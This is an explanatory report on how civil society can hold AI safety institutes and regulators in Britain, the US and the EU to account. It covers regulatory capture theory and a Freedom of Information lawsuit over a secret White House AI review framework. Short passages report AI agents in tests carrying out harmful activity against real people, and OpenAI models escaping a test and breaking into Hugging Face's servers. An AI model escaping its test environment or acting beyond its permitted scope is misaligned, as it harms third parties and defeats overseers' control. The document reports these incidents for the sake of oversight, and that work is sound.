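# Civil society as a watchdog over AI safety institutes and regulators

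## Which public bodies oversee AI safety, and what would it mean to watch them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without legal power over the companies that build them. A regulator is a public body that can make or enforce rules. Britain and the United States both set up institutes in 2023 and other countries followed, while the European Union chose regulation and set up an AI Office within its executive, the European Commission. All these bodies spend public money and make judgements that others rely on, so somebody has to check them. Parliaments, courts and auditors do part of that work, and civil society does another part. Civil society here means non-governmental groups, academic and independent researchers, and journalists, as distinct from the state and companies. A watchdog is an outside group that gathers information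 on a public body, judges its conduct and presses for consequences.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

British ministers created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without legislation, according to Rost (2026) in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He maintained that its work would not change, but according to his ministry's announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the summer of 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that ministry. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under the Cabinet Office's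 *Machinery of Government changes*, and its GOV.UK entry now lists it there. At the end of November the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on its own website, where the foot of the page still named the old ministry. Because no statute defines the institute's purpose, ministers could rename it and narrow its subject without a vote in Parliament.

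The British lab is well funded for a body with so little basis in law. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put its staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The UK's AI safety testing institute cannot compel a company to do anything. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, and they can decline. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, apparently left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time while giving access to American testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times. Politico's anonymous sources,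 cited in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, attributed the decision to a White House request that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI withhold new models from the British until the US government had tested them. By mid-October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he would not promise that this would last. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

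In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Clark, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and made no promises about the institute. A year later Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). The institute answers to Narayan, who now has a seat at the Cabinet table, and through him to the Prime Minister and Parliament.

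### The American centre

The American counterpart has had three names in three years. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of President Biden, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*). By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The likely reason is an executive order requiring federal bodies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes.

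The tasks have changed less than the names. The task list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to test models for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also to be industry's main contact in the US government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Putting those jobs in one office raises concern about regulatory capture, in which a public body gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees.

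Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the centre remains and now works under the Commerce secretary's directives. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Like the British institute, it relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added agreements on new terms with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models.

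The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, does have enforcement powers. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar everyone but US nationals from two Anthropic models, then dropped the ban less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as a major change in how Washington controls advanced AI. The centre's own list of tasks includes no comparable power.

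It has become hard to say whom the centre answers to. Formally, it answers to the Commerce secretary through NIST. But the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported. NIST's head has been acting director since. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cyber chiefs. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Congress can also demand answers from the centre, and in August it began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies,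 predicts that the new Democratic majorities will question the centre's mission, capacity and independence.

### The EU's AI Office and the network of institutes

The AI Office is the only regulator of the three. The Commission set it up by a decision of January 2024, and the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, came into force later that year. Under the Act, the Commission alone supervises the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and does so through the Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office is part of the Commission, so its funding comes from the Commission's budget and is harder to single out than that of the British or American bodies. The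 Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can remove it by a vote of censure, and to the Union's courts.

The structure around the Office consists of an AI Board, a Scientific Panel, an Advisory Forum and the national authorities of 27 member states. In early 2026, Rost found that most of it was not yet working.

The institutes also meet in a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no power over companies or its members. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, including one on AI agents that the AI Security Institute reported in July 2025. Rost regards the network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal because the United States withdrew from joint testing. That may overstate the break, since NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes evaluations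 that the Americans completed with the British that year. Still, the export ban of June 2026 unsettled the other institutes. According to Yoo's *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026), delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to American government information before any similar action.

### Accountability in three steps

A public body is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it and attach consequences. Rost takes this idea from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who divides accountability into information, debate and judgment. The body informs a forum, such as a parliament or a court, of what it has done. The forum questions it, and consequences follow, which may be a sanction, a reform or a finding that the body did nothing wrong.

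Britain's AI Security Institute does best at informing. It publishes test results, a Frontier AI Trends Report and its testing software, Inspect. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in its own tests had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations" (quoted in The Indian Express), and in October it published an inquiry into why one model had done so. But it chooses what to publish. Rost points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses early access. The case of Mythos 5.1 became widely known only after the Financial Times reported it.

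Questioning has gone less smoothly. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Almost two months later its chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the director that the institute had not confirmed the request until that week and had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. Replying to a further letter from Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on trust and AI security and looked forward to meeting it in October. The Prime Minister was also asked about Mythos 5.1 in the Commons. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, he replied that AI poses risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safer, which did not settle the question of access.

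Consequences are the weak step in holding the institute to account. A select committee can summon witnesses and publish criticism, but it cannot dismiss a director, cut a budget or order a test. Ministers can do all three. So far they have renamed the institute, moved it and increased its funding to suit their own priorities, apparently without regard to any public verdict on the quality of its testing. Rost rates its accountability "adequate", the second-highest of four grades, because of its publications and parliamentary scrutiny. That looks generous, given that Rost's own test requires "demonstrated enforcement" and the paper cites none against the institute. Rost also acknowledges that the grades are one analyst's judgement.

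### Checking the companies and checking the checkers

One difficulty with that grade is that it covers both the companies' answerability to the institute and the institute's answerability to anybody else. People often confuse the two. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from the chair of the Commons science committee, raises both on one page. She first asks the minister about the companies, and whether AI developers test their systems robustly enough before release. She then asks how the chair of ARIA, a public research-funding agency, can keep that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic, and what assessment the government made of the conflict of interest. This second question is about a public body, so even a perfect safety record at Anthropic would not answer it.

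The same event can raise questions about both a company and the institute. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a June 2026 exchange in which a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, and that the company had released the model regardless. Watchdogs will want to know whether Anthropic fixed the flaws, how serious the institute's staff thought they were, whom in government the staff told and what ministers did next. If the reports about Mythos 5.1 are right, the questions about that model lead beyond the company and the institute to the White House, which owes British citizens no explanation.

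### Who does the watching

Legal groups know which duties bind a public body and how to use records laws and courts to enforce them. They also notice when officials change how they have to account for their decisions. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy.

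Policy institutes are good at comparing what a government announces with what it has bound itself to do. When Narayan set out new safeguards in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that stronger protections would be "considered" and near-miss reporting "looked at", with no new regulatory power and no timetable. After Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned of superficial scrutiny that would clear systems before they were ready, and called for evaluation to be kept separate from industry partnerships.

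Academic evaluators can judge whether a test measures what a public body thinks it measures. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists will pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way, so the tester has to read every step. If a government has published its evaluation method, outsiders can raise the same objection without inside information.

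Journalists can uncover information that nobody meant to publish. News organisations revealed the American centre's shift towards the White House and the withholding of Mythos 5.1, relying partly on anonymous sources. Such reporting is limited because readers cannot check those sources and officials can decline to comment. Journalists can also raise broader questions, such as whether the UK's institute is still fit for purpose, which Taylor (2026) asks in *The UK's AI Security Institute*.

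None of these groups can impose consequences itself, so each has to take what it knows to a forum that can. These forums differ greatly in the means available to them.

### Little law to break

Outsiders can judge a regulator's conduct against the law that governs it. If the Commission fined a company without giving it a hearing, or left the Act's rules on general-purpose models unenforced, a critic could cite the relevant article, and in some cases a court could rule on it. No comparable law requires the British institute to test a given model, finish testing before launch or warn anyone of what it finds. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, neither the company nor the institute broke a rule. General public law, including the law on access to records, still applies to the institute, but it governs how the institute handles records and money far more than how well it tests AI.

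An oversight body that needs a company's goodwill to get access to its next model has a reason to soften public criticism of the last one. When a published evaluation is mild, outsiders can rarely tell whether the body held back or found no serious problems.

One could fairly reply that a body that cannot fine or ban anyone has less power to misuse, and that a statute does not guarantee openness. Rost grades the accountability of the EU's arrangements "strained", below the British institute's, because so much of the Act existed only on paper when he wrote. The Act's powers over general-purpose models have applied only since August, so that comparison may change. The British institute also publishes a good deal that no law requires it to publish, but nothing prevents a body that publishes voluntarily from stopping. The American centre used to publish its research too. When it stopped, members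 of Congress could ask why, but they could not hold it to a duty to publish, because its list of tasks contains none.

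## Why would a public safety body need outside watchers?

Officials can act in good faith and still gradually come to favour the companies they deal with every week. Economists and political scientists have studied this tendency for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries, and some have proposed giving outsiders a formal role in preventing it.

### Capture and how to recognise it

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms may want regulation, because requirements such as licences keep new competitors out. According to *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence in the United States, most people in AI debates still mean this by "capture". Later scholars, including Daniel Carpenter, widened the idea to include rules that are too weak. His chapter on American drug regulation in *Preventing Regulatory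 Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss, deals with "corrosive" capture, in which industry pressure weakens protection.

Wei and colleagues adapt Carpenter's definition of capture and two others into a two-part test. A policy must run against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it through a particular mechanism. A bad decision made without industry influence therefore doesn't count as capture, and neither does a rule that benefits the public, even if a company lobbied hard for it.

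This is a hard test for a watchdog to meet, because it has to show what the public interest required and then trace the decision back to the companies. The public interest is contentious in AI, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. A mild report on a new model would not meet either part of the test unless outsiders also knew what the testers had found and whom they had talked to. Some warning signs are easier to see. One of the captured outcomes the study lists is an agency with two missions that achieves only one, and the American centre's double role creates that risk.

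### Police patrols and fire alarms

Lawmakers hand technical work to agencies whose staff know more about it. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes how scholars disagree about the consequences. Some assume that expert officials will mislead lawmakers, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Others think that oversight is enough to prevent this.

The best-known argument for the optimists comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which compares two ways the US Congress can supervise an agency. In a "police patrol", lawmakers look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. With a "fire alarm", they enable citizens and interest groups to do the monitoring by giving them access to information, standing (the legal right to bring a case) to challenge the agency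 in court, and help in organising.

Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture on the theory, explains why lawmakers will prefer alarms to patrols. Members of Congress want re-election, so they look for credit and avoid blame. Patrols take up their time and may turn up problems that no voter cares about. Alarms direct them to the complaints their constituents actually have, while the groups do the monitoring at their own expense. A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore still have its agencies under control.

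The theory is incomplete because somebody still has to answer the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that procedures reduce but do not remove the need for individual legislators to step in, and that the procedures sometimes work only because a legislator does. Rachel Potter, another critic whose work Magazinnik also covers, argues that agencies act first and can arrange their own processes to suit themselves, rather than simply obeying the procedures Congress gives them.

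Both criticisms apply to the AI institutes. Britain's institute chooses what to publish, so it largely controls what outsiders can raise an alarm about. Because few laws constrain it, outsiders also have little to take to court. The Commons committee that did want to question it in 2026 struggled to arrange a meeting.

### A third player in the game

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that outsiders should not only raise the alarm but also be present when the regulator and the company make deals. The argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

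The argument starts from an example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which an agency tries to cut a factory's sulphur pollution. The firm can make a real effort or evade the rules. The agency can overlook technical breaches by a firm that is trying, or enforce every rule to the letter.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes a real effort | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
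| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict whatever the firm does. These incentives create a prisoner's dilemma. If the two meet only once, both follow them and end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, though both would be better off with 100 tons at $2 million.

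Repeated meetings can solve the problem. Suppose each side plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. A firm that evades the rules in one round gains $1 million but faces strict enforcement in the next. With Scholz's figures, cooperation holds as long as each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

That solution brings the risk of capture. When the same officials deal with the same few firms for years, cooperation grows, but so does corruption, because both sides learn whom they can trust with a favour. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier found, in a study of 96 Australian regulators, that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and recruited many of them from that industry. Those findings are equally consistent with healthy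 cooperation and with capture. The usual remedies, such as rotating staff and narrowing officials' discretion, damage cooperation along with corruption.

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the agency wants. A captured agency gives weight α to the firm's interests and 1 − α to its own. Using Scholz's figures, and valuing 25 tons of sulphur at $1 million, an agency facing a firm that evades gets 2 − 3α from flexibility and 3 − 6α from strictness. Once α passes one third, the agency prefers to let the firm off, so the firm can cheat safely.

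Some sympathy for the firm does good, however. At the same one-third point, the agency also loses its incentive to pile extra demands on a firm that is already making an effort. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and want to keep it without letting cheats go free. They think social disapproval can do this if it falls on the right conduct. Suppose public criticism costs the agency the equivalent of $1 million whenever it lets a cheat off. The tipping point for leniency towards cheats then rises to two thirds, while the one for fairness towards honest firms stays at one third. Between those points, the agency treats honest firms reasonably and punishes cheats.

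This is the job they give to public interest groups, in an arrangement that they call tripartism. The group gets three rights:

1. It sees all the information the regulator sees.
2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

The third right lets the group act against a firm directly. All three rights help it enforce what the political scientist Robert Axelrod calls a metanorm, a rule that people should punish those who fail to punish. In Axelrod's simulations, such rules made stable compliance much more likely. The plainest example is workplace safety, where most Australian states had by then moved towards letting elected union representatives accompany inspectors, attend the meetings that follow, receive the reports and pursue a case that the inspector drops.

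Ayres and Braithwaite say their argument is purely theoretical and call for it to be tested in practice. They also warn that legal rights are not enough for a group that has no power or information of its own, and that the state may have to pay for the group's technical advisers.

### What the theory means for AI institutes

Braithwaite and Grabosky linked soft enforcement to conditions much like those at the British and American institutes, which deal with a handful of developers in one industry and return to the same ones with each new model.

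Besides access to the models, the institutes need scarce expertise. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible leaders on AI policy either have industry ties or would look for an industry job after government. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, whose work Magazinnik also summarises, argue that government cannot match private pay, so the people who stay and build up expertise tend to be those who care most about policy, and they do it in return for discretion. If that is right, an institute's best staff will care strongly about policy and work without close supervision.

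In Scholz's example the agency can punish the firm, but a company dealing with an AI safety institute holds the stronger threat, because it can withhold its next model. An institute can therefore be lenient even if its staff have no sympathy for the industry.

The theory doesn't prove that capture has already happened, and the two main studies of capture in AI focus more on policymaking in general than on the institutes. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, most of them American and none then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

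| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence through researchers | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: deference to prominent technologists | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
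| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, capture of private auditors and standards bodies, public relations | 3 to 6 each |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

The counts reflect which channels informed people thought were important, not how often each one is used. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, the reverse of Stigler's. Agenda-setting and information management are probably the channels that matter most for an institute, because a tester who relies on the developer to explain a model may also adopt the developer's view of which risks are worth testing. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews predate the current arrangements in all three jurisdictions.

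*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, looks for mechanisms of regulatory capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, conflicts of interest and evasion of the law. Two researchers then read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five articles came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits.

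They recorded 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and cases of companies disregarding or stretching existing law. Forty-nine articles contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation. The findings about public officials bear more directly on who should watch the state. Ten cases involved prominent people moving between government and industry (six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France), and in four of them officials held a stake in a company while in office.

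Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and the figure of 249 should not be read as an estimate of it. It includes breaches of privacy and copyright law, which may show contempt for a regulator but not influence over it. The method also depends heavily on judgement. Before they discussed their differences, the two readers had marked identical mechanisms in only 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researners' own collection and 3% of the Reuters reports, which suggests that the choice of articles strongly affected the result.

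### The case against outside watchers

Democracies already pay people to watch public bodies and give them powers that campaigners lack. A parliamentary committee can summon officials, a state auditor can examine spending and a court can strike down an unlawful decision. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that the US Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, considers Congress poorly designed for oversight but still finds that its oversight has a significant effect on agencies. One could argue from this that unelected campaign groups add little except pressure.

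Much official oversight starts with outsiders. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring, often in response to groups dissatisfied with an agency. In Britain, press reports brought the Mythos 5.1 case to light. Auditors and judges have limited reach because neither normally decides whether a test of an AI model was any good.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because companies can complain to the legislature too. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, so a legislature that waits for complaints may hear mostly from companies. Outsiders also may not be the best remedy, since Parliament could hire more technical staff of its own.

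Companies can also capture the watchdogs. Academics often need industry money or computing power, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a circle of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that public interest groups can become corrupt, but they would keep each group's position open to challenge rather than appoint another guardian over it. If many groups can see the same information, one that gives in to industry risks losing its place to a rival.

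A weak watchdog group can be replaced only if it has rivals. Few organisations can examine a frontier model evaluation, and they may share funders or depend on the same companies for access, so a replacement could have the same weakness.

Officials also have reason to be wary because campaigners may politicise technical work. A group that opposes AI in the workplace has an interest in presenting test results as alarming, whatever the tests found. One can reply that ministers made the subject political first, for example when they took bias and freedom of speech out of the British institute's remit. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees also thought that technical detail favours companies and shuts out others with a stake in the outcome.

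The reply justifies public argument about what an institute should test, but not disputing a sound result because it is unwelcome. In practice, campaigners may do both at once. Ayres and Braithwaite limited their simplest model to enforcing rules that lawmakers had already settled. AI institutes have few such rules, so it is harder to tell whether a watchdog is enforcing the law or promoting its own policy.

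Exposure might also make an institute timid. Staff who expect hostile readers may hedge their findings, avoid admitting mistakes or publish less. But an institute already has a reason to be timid towards the companies, and outside criticism gives it a reason to be firm. Britain's institute disclosed the harmful conduct of agents in its own tests, so scrutiny has not silenced it. One disclosure is weak evidence, though, and the tripartism model does not settle the matter because it assumes a firm that cannot withdraw. A developer that dislikes a campaign group's involvement can stop sending models to the British or American testers, and the testers can stop publishing. A watchdog that pressed both hard could end up with less to examine. That danger is smaller at the European Commission's AI Office, which does not rely on developers' goodwill.

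## What happened when a US group asked to see the government's rules for reviewing AI models?

In August 2026 Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four federal agencies for the rules under which the government reviews advanced AI models before release. The group uses research and lawsuits to resist what it sees as a slide towards authoritarian government. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Twelve weeks later the agencies refused to release any records.

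### The order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order lets companies choose whether to take part. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan, and rules out any compulsory licence or permit for releasing one.

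Agencies had 60 days to draw up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified set of benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order leaves undefined. Under the framework, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a developer asks the government whether its new model is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access up to 30 days before any other outsider. Selected organisations, called "trusted partners", can then get early access too. The order does not classify the framework. It also provides for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE.

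On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Just because something was unclassified, the official said, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies met officials in Washington to review what was still a "current draft", according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune. Forlini could not establish whether the framework was final, a question that later became legally important.

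Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* adds the White House's argument that tests related to national security could contain classified information. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to "hide how the program works".

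### From request to lawsuit in 25 days

Protect Democracy sent its requests on 7 August. They went to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which are both White House offices, to the Treasury, and to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The government's AI testing centre was not among them. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) lists six kinds of record:

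1. the full text of the framework
2. the companies taking part in it, invited to or considered for it
3. the legal authority for it
4. the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE
5. the companies taking part in GOLD EAGLE, invited to or considered for it
6. the legal authority for GOLD EAGLE

The group also asked for records of how each agency handled the request, including the search terms it used. Asking for these records is useful because a requester who knows where an agency looked can later argue that it did not look hard enough.

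An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request. A requester whose main business is informing the public can ask for faster handling if the matter is urgent, and the agency must decide within ten days whether to grant it. Protect Democracy argued that the information it wanted would be out of date within weeks, since every new model passed through a process that the public could not see. It also noted that Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information through GOLD EAGLE. Finally, it cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent evaluators had published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but outsiders still could not tell whether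 the government's own review tested for such behaviour.

ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had few resources for the search. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to speed up the request and appealed the next day. The export bureau and the Treasury did not decide within the ten days whether to speed up their handling of the request. The science office wanted the request submitted another way, so its response period restarted on 25 August.

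The group sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish their search by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month, along with a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it.

Protect Democracy's web page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That is an overstatement, since companies don't formally need permission to release a model. But developers may not feel free to decline a voluntary review after the June export ban, when the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

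### Pressure from left and right

As the lawsuit was starting, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as the consumer group Public Citizen.

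The letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but its signatories accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture and lock in those companies' lead, and that members of Congress drafting laws on frontier AI needed to read it.

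The way officials handled the document gives the worry about capture some basis. According to Gold, they generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Ayres and Braithwaite would let a public interest group see everything the regulator sees, but here the largest companies saw the rules and the public interest groups did not.

The letter had no legal force, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret the day after the letter was dated.

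### Thirty records, sixty pages

The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy cut its request to four items: the framework's text, any material the government had given companies about the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. It no longer asked for lists of the companies that took part.

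The agencies refused to release the key documents despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account of their reply is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site that worked from the letter and index on Protect Democracy's website. ONCD wrote on 30 October, on behalf of all four defendants, that they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and that no part of any of them was fit for release.

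| Withheld record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3, 4 |

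The refusal still revealed that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the document meant to govern the practice. For the legal authority behind both schemes, the agencies pointed only to a draft of the executive order, written nine days before Trump signed it and seven weeks before the White House announced GOLD EAGLE. Either nobody produced a separate legal analysis or the agencies read the request narrowly.

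The index also lists nothing that looks like terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the search may have missed them. Protect Democracy can challenge the search as well as the exemptions.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November. If the dispute continues, the law will require the agencies to prove that each refusal is justified, usually through sworn statements. The judge will decide the matter afresh and may read the documents in private.

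### National security, other statutes and internal advice

Exemption 1 protects records that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. The agencies claimed it for the framework and for the messages about trusted partners, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy had tried to avoid this argument by saying in its complaint that it wanted only the unclassified rules, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

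The official who spoke to reporters in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. He may have misspoken. The seven pages may also mix classified passages with ordinary procedure. In that case, the agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate, but they maintain that no part can be separated. Somebody may also have classified the document after the request arrived. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows this only document by document, and the agency's head, deputy or senior official for classification must take part in it or direct it.

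Judges seldom second-guess officials who predict harm to national security, so Protect Democracy will probably do better by asking who classified these pages, when, and how officials came to share classified material with companies. The agencies may have an innocent explanation, since some company staff hold security clearances, but they would have to give it.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires officials to keep secret. Courts sometimes treat it as nearly the same issue as Exemption 1. In a case against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the judge found that both exemptions depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods (summarised in Department of Justice, 2025). The agency there relied on the National Security Act, while for the AI records the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing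 Act, which Congress was deciding whether to renew.

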